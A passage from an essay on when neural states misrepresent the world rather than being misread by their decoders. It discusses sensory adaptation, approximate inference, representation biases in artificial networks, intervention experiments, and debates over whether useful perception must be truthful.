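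The information that the decoder supposedly missed may not be there. Suppose that lowering the contrast of a stimulus reduces both firing rates by the same proportion. Before adaptation, a weaker stimulus moving at 16 degrees, with 62.5% of the usual response, then produces rates of 15 and 10, the same as a strong stimulus at 10 degrees after adaptation. A decoder that receives only these two rates can't tell the two cases apart. To get both right, it needs some signal about what the person has recently seen. If the brain sends such a signal and the decoder doesn't use it, the decoder is at fault, but if there is no such signal, the fault lies in a code that uses the same state for two directions.

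Other evidence suggests that adaptation needn't destroy information. In *Adaptation shapes the representational geometry in mouse V1* (2025), researchers showed mice one striped pattern more often than others. Individual neurons came to respond less to patterns with similar orientations, but a linear decoder could distinguish those patterns better than before. If a mouse misjudged them, a lack of information in V1 wouldn't be the cause.

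However, a decoder that never adjusts can't fully explain how recent experience affects perception. In *Attractive serial dependence overcomes repulsive neuronal adaptation*, Sheehan and Serences (2022) asked people to judge the orientations of a series of patterns. The participants' judgements were biased towards the previous orientation, but a decoder that made no allowance for adaptation produced estimates from their visual cortex activity that were biased away from it. Of the models compared in the study, only those whose readout accounted for adaptation could explain both results. If we had used the decoder that ignored adaptation to identify misrepresentations, we would have attributed to the participants the opposite of the error they made.

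Some pairs of tones half an octave apart can sound like either a step up or a step down. If other tones come first, people tend to hear the step that passes through the pitches of those tones. *Decoding contextual influences on auditory perception from primary auditory cortex* (2024) reports that, in recordings from ferrets and humans, the decoded pitches of the pair shifted away from the earlier tones. This shift lengthens the step that people hear, so listeners can't simply be choosing the shorter of the two steps between the decoded pitches.

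### Errors from approximate inference

A person may judge the same picture differently on different occasions. Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012), in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong*, argue that in complex tasks most of this variability comes from suboptimal inference, meaning that the brain infers the state of the world using a wrong or simplified model of how its evidence arises. Researchers often attribute the variability to random noise in the neurons instead.

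They begin with a politician whose true approval rating is 60%. Every week one company polls 900 people and another polls 100. The best estimate gives the larger poll a weight of 0.9 and the smaller one a weight of 0.1. A politician who doesn't know the sample sizes might just average the two. The best estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points and the simple average about 2.6, although both use the same polls and averaging adds no randomness.

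Suppose that true support is 60%, and one week the large poll reports 60% and the small one 68%. The best estimate from the two polls is 60.8%, but the politician takes their average, 64%. Of the 4-point error, 3.2 points come from using the wrong weights, and the other 0.8 would have remained with the right ones. We could say the fault lies in how the politician reads the polls, since they are as accurate as their sizes allow. But the 64% figure is also false, and the politician will go on to use it.

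In the brain, the output of one stage is the input to the next. If a process combines two good signals badly, it produces a state with the wrong content, which later stages may read correctly. The same failure can then be described as faulty decoding of the two signals or as misrepresentation in the resulting state, because the process both decodes the signals and helps encode that state. For example, if the mistake in pareidolia happens after the FFA, when a later process produces a state that means "person", the misrepresentation is in that later state rather than in the FFA.

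Another of Beck and colleagues' examples shows that we can't always divide the blame for an error between the input and its decoder. Two model neurons are used to distinguish whether a striped patch is tilted 5 degrees one way or the other. The image contains a little random noise. The first neuron's pixel weights are optimal for these patches, while the second's are optimal for patches with stripes half as wide. Over 100 presentations of the same tilt, the standard deviation of the second neuron's response was 54 times that of the first. Beck and colleagues attribute more than 98% of the second neuron's variability to the wrong weights. Yet removing the noise from the image would eliminate all of it. Since correcting either the input or the decoder's weights would eliminate nearly all the errors, it makes little sense to ask which is responsible for most of them.

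Errors can also occur without noise. Rotating a handwritten 2 by different amounts produces a curved path through the space of possible images. A recogniser might approximate this path with a straight line near the typical examples, and do the same for the 3. It will then mistake some strongly rotated 2s for 3s because they lie closer to the line for 3, even though each image is a perfect 2. As with the one-threshold decoder, the input contains the information needed for the right answer, but the method is too simple to extract it.

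Beck and colleagues think such approximations are unavoidable. For many problems, including identifying the odours in a mixture of thousands, exact inference takes exponentially more time as the number of possibilities grows. If no brain could do better, it seems harsh to say the decoder is at fault, although its output may still be false.

Their view can be tested by comparing people's judgements about moving striped patches and moving dots. They expect neurons that analyse motion to handle the patches more efficiently. Suppose the patches and dots carry equal information about the direction of motion. If people's errors come from noise inside the brain, judgements about both should be equally variable. If the errors come from a mismatch between the stimulus and the brain's method, judgements about the dots should be more variable.

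The evidence on Beck and colleagues' broader claim is mixed. The Drugowitsch Lab (2016) describes a study by Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues that identified inference as the main source of variability in behaviour, ahead of noise in the senses or in choosing an action. This supports looking at inference, but inference can vary because it is noisy as well as because it uses a bad approximation. Beck and colleagues also expect errors to grow with the complexity of the problem. In Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert's *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* (2014), people combined evidence with probabilities shown on a screen. They performed below the optimum, but more complicated probabilities made little difference.

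### Artificial networks

In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit and inspect the network's own decoder, which is its later layers. They can therefore check how well an outside decoder identifies what the network uses.

*Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) discusses networks that learned to answer two questions about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was on. The hard question, a more difficult version of XOR, was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The networks answered both perfectly on new lists. But in the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in activity and the hard one for only about 5%. This is partly because networks tend to learn simple features first. Training a network on the hard question first narrowed the gap.

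The network's own output reads both features from this layer without error, so by the third-level account neither is misrepresented. But common methods of analysis would mostly detect the easy feature. A network trained on both questions looked very similar to one trained only on the easy question. An unrestricted linear decoder can in principle recover a weak signal as well as a strong one, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that in practice noise distorts weak signals more, and so do the penalties on large weights that researchers use to cope with noise. A decoder affected in this way could make many mistakes about the hard feature, and a researcher who attributed them to the network would wrongly conclude that the network misrepresents that feature.

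Lampinen and colleagues also describe a more extreme possibility, homomorphic encryption, which is a way to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces another encrypted state, which someone with the key could decrypt to get the result of the same step in an ordinary computation. Such a system could use its states without error even though every decoder without the key failed. An outside decoder's failure therefore does not by itself show that a state misrepresents something.

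### What an intervention would have to show

Many experiments test whether a system uses a state by silencing or replacing it. Suppose an experimenter replaces the neuron's firing rate of 60 in response to a socket with a rate of 20, and the one-threshold decoder stops outputting "face". This shows that the state caused the output, but not that the state was at fault, because the right replacement can correct the output whether the decoder is good or bad.

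Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, similarly distinguish a component's causal relevance, meaning that changing it changes the behaviour, from its causal role, meaning what it does. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing a brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the region. The sudden silencing also disturbs other circuits, so its effect doesn't reveal the region's own function. In language models, later components can partly compensate when researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers say in advance what operation a component performs, which downstream quantities should change after an intervention, and which should not.

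For assigning fault, a more informative experiment is to leave the states as they are and change only the readout. The experimenter has to check all the cases and not just the errors, because any single answer is easy to correct at the expense of others. This test gives the following results for the main examples:

| Example | A change in the readout that corrects the errors | What else the change does | Where the fault lies |
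|---|---|---|---|
| 90 faces and 10 sockets all produce state F | Answer "no face" for F | Makes the answer wrong for all 90 faces | The state |
| Rates of 20, 40 and 60 | Add a second threshold at 50 | Nothing | The readout |
| Prism glasses | Reach right for pattern A and left for B | Causes errors when the glasses come off | The readout, if only reaches with the glasses count |
| Adapted neurons | Double n₁ | Causes errors about stimuli seen without adaptation | The readout, if it has a signal about recent experience |

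Baker and colleagues describe neural stitching, a technique that could provide part of the evidence in artificial networks. Researchers feed one network's activity into the later layers of another and see whether performance suffers. If the second network's later layers get the right answers from states that the first network handled wrongly, at least one realistic readout could use the information in those states. A simpler version is to freeze a network's early layers, retrain the later ones, and test them on new pictures.

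In either version, the new readout must have access to the same units as the old one and be no more powerful. Otherwise the result shows only that a better decoder was possible, which is true of almost any state that retains the information. The experimenter also has to show that the original readout depended on these states, which is hard. Lampinen and colleagues warn that researchers usually choose where to intervene with the same methods that miss weak signals, and that a strong intervention on one feature can mask the contribution of others.

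Nobody can connect one person's visual cortex to another's motor system, and Baker and colleagues note that interventions on the brain often affect whole regions rather than particular cells. Studying learning might be a substitute for such experiments. If someone in prism glasses learned to reach correctly while the responses of their visual cortex stayed the same, the change must have happened downstream, and there would be more reason to count the earlier errors as misuse. If the visual responses changed as well, practice alone would not show which change had corrected the reach.

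## Whether useful states can be false and accurate states useless

A neural state can serve its owner well even if it is false, and badly even if it is true. When a hand closes on empty air, for example, the state that guided it failed at its task, but that failure alone doesn't show that the state was false. This is a serious objection to the usefulness-relative account, because if it is right, failing to serve a task can't be what makes a state false.

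Baker and colleagues contrast practical usefulness with usefulness for knowledge. They suggest that, for some animals, a state with the content "a predator is nearby" may be more useful if it errs towards false positives, since running from nothing is much less harmful than failing to run from a predator.

### A good alarm that is usually wrong

Suppose an animal loses 100 units if it misses a predator, 1 unit if it flees needlessly, and nothing if it flees from a real predator. If p is the chance that a predator is near, the animal loses 100p on average by staying and 1 − p by fleeing. Fleeing is therefore better whenever 100p > 1 − p, or p > 1/101.

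Suppose that a predator causes 3 in every 100 rustles in the grass, and that at each rustle an animal loses 0.97 units on average by fleeing and 3 by staying. The animal should have an alarm state that occurs at every rustle and makes it run. If the alarm means "predator", it is false 97 times in 100. A state that meant "no predator" at each rustle would be right 97 times in 100, but an animal that stayed because of it would lose 300 units over 100 rustles, compared with 97 for the animal that runs.

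Philosophers have other examples of useful inaccuracy. A comment on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2019) describes Christopher Peacocke's example of a prey animal that sees a predator 30 feet away as 20 feet away and is therefore more likely to survive. It also cites a 2019 paper by Adrienne Prettyman on real cases in which systematic inaccuracies in human spatial vision help people tell things apart.

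Whether the alarm is false depends on what it means, and there are at least three candidates:

| Meaning of the alarm | At a rustle with no predator | When it would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Predator" | False | Whenever no predator is near |
| "The chance of a predator is above 1 in 101" | True | When the animal's evidence makes a predator less likely than that |
| "Flee" | Neither true nor false | Never false, though perhaps inappropriate |

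On the first reading, the alarm fails 97 times if its task is to detect predators. If its task is to keep the animal alive with the least effort, it arguably never fails, because running is the best response to every rustle. So a defender of the usefulness-relative account who chooses the survival task can't also say that a state is false when it fails its task. The defender can still use the task to determine the alarm's content, and then count the alarm as false whenever no predator is present. The alarm helps the animal survive only because predators cause three of the rustles, which is a reason to say that the alarm is about predators.

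The second reading removes the conflict between use and truth, but it also removes nearly all the errors. The alarm is true at all 100 rustles, and would be wrong only if the animal misjudged its evidence, for instance by responding to rain as it does to a rustle. Similarly, the FFA's response to a socket would be correct if it meant "possibly a face", since the coarse information available 160 milliseconds after the socket appears may well indicate a reasonable chance of a face.

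It is also odd for the alarm's content to depend on how much the animal loses by running. The readings could be tested by changing that loss. If a needless flight lost the animal 10 units instead of 1, it should flee only when the chance of a predator exceeds 1 in 11, so it should ignore rustles. If the alarm state then stopped occurring at rustles, it would be closely tied to what the animal should do. If the state still occurred but the animal stayed put, some later process must be adjusting for the loss, and there would be more reason to say that the state is about predators or how likely they are.

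An animal doesn't need false alarms if it has an accurate state for "3% chance of a predator" and a separate rule about when to run. It could flee on exactly the same occasions as a nervous animal that relies on false alarms. The false alarm is useful only when a single state has to both represent the danger and trigger flight.

### The argument that fitness beats truth

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman and his colleagues think that perception is generally useful but untrue. According to their interface theory, perception is like a computer desktop, whose icons help people use the machine without showing what is inside it. If they are right, there is little point in asking whether the FFA misrepresents a socket, because perception doesn't describe the world.

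Their main argument is a theorem about natural selection. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, illustrate it with an animal that has two sensory states, x₁ and x₂, and lives among three foods:

| Food | Share of all food | Chance of producing x₁ | Chance of producing x₂ | Benefit to the animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
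| B | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| C | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

The animal has to choose between an item that produces x₁ and one that produces x₂. An animal with the "Truth" strategy works out which food most probably caused each state. For x₁ that is B, with a probability of 9/13, and for x₂ it is C, with a probability of 3/5. Since B is better than C, the animal chooses x₁. An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy instead averages the benefits over all the foods that could have caused each state. The averages are

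- for x₁: (1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 5
- for x₂: (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6

This animal chooses x₂ and eats better because it takes account of the one-in-five chance of getting A. In the predator case, too, the most probable cause of a rustle is harmless, so an animal that acted only on its best guess would stay.

Prakash and colleagues conclude that Fitness-only animals would tend to drive Truth animals to extinction. They argue that if we pick the benefits and frequencies of the world's states at random, Fitness-only strictly dominates with a probability of at least (n − 3)/(n − 1), where n is the number of sensory states. This minimum is one third for 4 sensory states and 98% for 101.

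The theorem supports a much weaker claim than the interface theory. The "Truth" strategy acts on a single best guess and ignores how uncertain that guess is. The winning strategy, which Prakash and colleagues call "Fitness-only", uses the correct probability of every food, so it uses more information about the world than "Truth" does. They explain that they put both strategies in this framework only to compare them fairly, and that they don't think perception infers the state of the objective world. Selection could also build in a preference for x₂ without the animal calculating anything. But in that case the theorem shows only that acting on a best guess is a bad policy, which someone who thinks perception is mostly accurate can accept.

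The figure of 98% also depends on the questionable assumption that the two strategies' preferences are unrelated, which Prakash and colleagues use in their 2017 preprint to calculate how often the strategies will prefer the same option. If each sensory state had only one possible cause, the best guess would always be right and the strategies would always agree, however many sensory states there were. How often the fitness strategy beats the truth strategy therefore depends on how much uncertainty the senses leave about the world.

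According to a rejoinder to critics in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), percepts are veridical representations of neither fitness nor objective features of the world. On this view, the interface theory can't be reconciled with truth by saying that percepts truly represent how beneficial things are. Defenders of the usefulness-relative account have good reason to resist this argument, since it would leave perceptual states with nothing to be wrong about.

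### When being useful requires being accurate

Too much or too little salt is bad for an animal. If it perceived only how bad its situation was, it would know that something was wrong but not whether to look for salt or water. According to Dalla Riva, in *Between Interface and Truth*, Anderson raised this objection to Hoffman's theory in 2015.

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez develops a similar thought with a model based on Hoffman's. An animal perceives a quantity, such as a banana's colour on a scale from green to black, as one of four ranked signals, and chooses whichever of three items has the highest signal. A perceptual scheme counts as truthful if a higher signal always stands for a higher quantity. When the best bananas are in the middle of the range, the animal's choices are worth 0.48 on average under the best truthful scheme, where a perfect item is worth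 1, and 0.67 under an interface scheme that gives green and black bananas the same signal. So far this agrees with Hoffman.

Martínez then adds a second source of information. Some bark beetles choose a tree by its smell and the colour of its bark. In the model, the ideal strength of the smell is 0.2 for dark trees and 0.8 for light ones, and the beetle learns the bark colour through another sense. The truthful scheme now scores 0.66, because the beetle can look for a low signal on dark trees and a high one on light trees. The best interface scheme scores 0.44. The truthful scheme does better as long as the two ideals are more than about 0.15 apart, which is the standard deviation of each benefit curve. When they are closer, one scheme suits both kinds of tree and the interface scheme does better again.

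The comparison isn't quite even, since Martínez seems to pair the interface schemes with a rule that ignores bark colour. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the beetle's more flexible response rather than its perception.

*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem. In its simulations, every agent knows its current task and responds as well as its perception allows. An agent sees each of 11 quantities of a resource as either red or green, and these colours stay the same when the task changes. Its perception counts as veridical if each colour covers an unbroken range of quantities. After 1,500 generations, veridical perception was the most common kind in 8% of simulations with one task, 12% with five, and 97% with 2,000.

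Berke and colleagues stress that the result is conditional. If perception could change with every goal, an animal could have a different interface for each. They think it mostly can't, since people still see an illusion after they learn that it is one, but they acknowledge that this is controversial. The simulations also assume that benefits change smoothly from one quantity to the next, which is plausible for salt and water but perhaps less so for other things. If benefits varied at random, giving neighbouring quantities the same colour would have no advantage.

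Dalla Riva gives a general proof for perception that stays fixed across tasks. If there are enough internal states, the best scheme separates any two conditions of the world that the animal's tasks treat differently, and it can merge conditions that no task distinguishes. Dalla Riva calls this ecological veridicality. The cost of merging two conditions with frequencies a and b is

ab/(a + b) × σ²

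where σ² is the average, over all tasks, of the squared difference between the values a task gives to the two conditions.

In the earlier example, faces made up 45% of the objects and face-like sockets 5%. If a face has the value 1 and a socket 0 in a tenth of a person's tasks, and both have the same value in the rest, then σ² is 0.1. Using one state for both then adds 0.045 × 0.1 = 0.0045 to the average squared error. This increase is small, but it is enough to favour separate states unless the brain needs those states for something more important.

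Perception can keep different things distinct and still get them wrong, however. Suppose a version of Peacocke's animal saw every distance as two thirds of its actual length. Its perception would preserve the order of all distances and merge none of them, so it would be truthful by Martínez's definition and ecologically veridical by Dalla Riva's. Yet it would misjudge every distance. These results are good evidence against the idea that selection makes perception unrelated to the world, but they don't show that useful states are true, and the nervous animal's false alarms remain just as useful.

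### Paying people to see differently

Schaffner, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Sensory perception relies on fitness-maximizing codes*, tested whether human vision adapts to what is rewarding. On each trial, participants saw two striped patches and chose the one whose stripes were closer to a 45-degree diagonal. There were two payment schemes:

- In the accuracy condition, every correct answer earned 15 Swiss francs and a wrong answer earned nothing.
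- In the reward condition, participants earned more the more diagonal their chosen patch was, from 1 franc for horizontal or vertical stripes to 46 for a perfect diagonal.

Both conditions used the same mixture of angles, in which stripes near horizontal and vertical were the most common. If all mistakes matter equally, a visual system with limited resources should devote most of them to the common angles. In the reward condition, mistakes about the rare diagonals tend to matter more, so the system should shift some of its resources to diagonals.

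Schaffner and colleagues modelled the precision of vision at each angle s as

J(s) ∝ k × f(s)^q

Here J is Fisher information, f is how common the angle is, k is the total amount of resources, and q is how closely precision follows frequency. General improvement with practice would raise k, whereas shifting resources towards the diagonals would lower q.

Twenty-five people did both conditions on different days. During training in the reward condition, k hardly changed and q fell by 0.29. By the end, q was 0.38 lower than in the accuracy condition. Horizontal and vertical stripes were about 3.4 times as common as perfect diagonals, so by the formula a difference of 0.38 in q reduces their relative advantage in precision over diagonals by about 37%.

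Before and after the training, participants also rotated a patch to match one they had just seen. After the reward condition, their estimates became more consistent for diagonals and less consistent for angles near horizontal and vertical. In a second experiment, 61 people trained with patches in only two of four places on the screen, and the reward group showed the shift only in those two places. This suggests a change in early vision, where different neurons respond to different parts of the visual field, and not just a new strategy for choosing.

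An artificial network trained on the same choices helps explain why the change might occur so early. Schaffner and colleagues trained the network for accuracy, froze its early layers, and retrained the later ones for reward. It still lost more reward than a network trained for reward from the start, even with larger later layers. Later layers can't recover information about an angle once the early layers have lost it.

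The evidence for a shift is reasonable but not overwhelming. Several key results only just pass the usual significance threshold (P = 0.04), and the conclusion about early vision relies mainly on behaviour. *Identifiability of Bayesian models of perception* offers some support for such inferences from behaviour, because its method recovered the known precision advantage for horizontal and vertical lines from people's estimates alone.

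Related experiments find that sensory precision depends on the stakes. *Rational inattention in mice* reports that mice changed how they encoded stimuli when the rewards changed but the physical environment didn't. In *Endogenous precision of the number sense*, people's sense of number became less precise as the range of possible numbers grew. The imprecision grew with the range raised to the power 1/2 when people estimated numbers and 3/4 when they compared them. One would expect these exponents if the brain balances reward in each task against the need to limit neural activity.

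None of this shows that the brain replaces the truth with something more profitable. In Schaffner and colleagues' model, vision still estimates the actual angle of the stripes, and payment changes only which angles it estimates well. Even when the middle of a range is the most rewarding, they describe how the brain could first estimate the quantity and then calculate how far it is from the ideal. In that case, it is best to estimate values near the most rewarding one less precisely, because mixing up two nearly ideal options loses very little reward.

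But limited precision does make some useful states false. After the reward training, someone may misjudge a nearly vertical line by more than before, although their visual system is now better suited to the payments. A code that serves accuracy can also produce false estimates. *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* attributes the illusion, in which surrounding lines make a line look tilted, to the visual system adjusting its coding to transmit as much information as possible. *Perceptual learning improves discrimination but does not reduce distortions in appearance* found that people who practised telling directions of motion apart got better at it but still misperceived the directions.

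### Perceptions that only guide action

On the third reading, the alarm means "flee", which can be useful but can't be true or false. Some philosophers defend a view of this kind and find it in Descartes, Malebranche and Helmholtz. They hold that some perceptual representations are practical, meaning that they prescribe actions, and so can be appropriate or inappropriate but not accurate or inaccurate.

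This at first seems to be what the usefulness-relative account needs. If a state's only function is to guide action, it can be wrong only by guiding action badly, and nobody can object that it was true all along. The alarm would still be a representation, but it would not be false 97% of the time.

The view still needs an account of what makes fleeing appropriate. If fleeing is appropriate only when a predator is near, the alarm is inappropriate for 97 of every 100 rustles, and it is again being judged by the state of the world. If fleeing is appropriate whenever the animal's evidence makes it the better choice, every alarm is appropriate, including the 97 needless ones. By that standard, an animal that bolts on much weaker evidence responds inappropriately even if it happens to escape a real predator. Both standards are reasonable ways to judge an instruction, but only the first counts the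 false alarms as errors.

Practical content is plausible for an alarm that always leads to flight, but less plausible for a state that an animal can use to run, hide or warn others depending on the circumstances, since no single instruction covers all these uses. Martínez's beetles are a simple case, because the same smell is a reason to accept a dark tree and to reject a light one. The smell signal has to carry information about the smell, not the instruction "settle here", and the beetle has to combine this information with what it knows about the bark.

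The FFA's response to faces seems to be of this more flexible kind, since people do many different things when they see a face. Baker and colleagues' example was that the brain misrepresents a socket as a face. The response could instead be read as "look here", which would be inappropriate if looking were a waste of time, but that content isn't about faces. For states like this one, practical content therefore doesn't capture the error in the example. It may save the account for simpler states such as the alarm, but only by providing a standard for good guidance. Whether the animal was wrong about the predator still depends on whether there was one in the grass.
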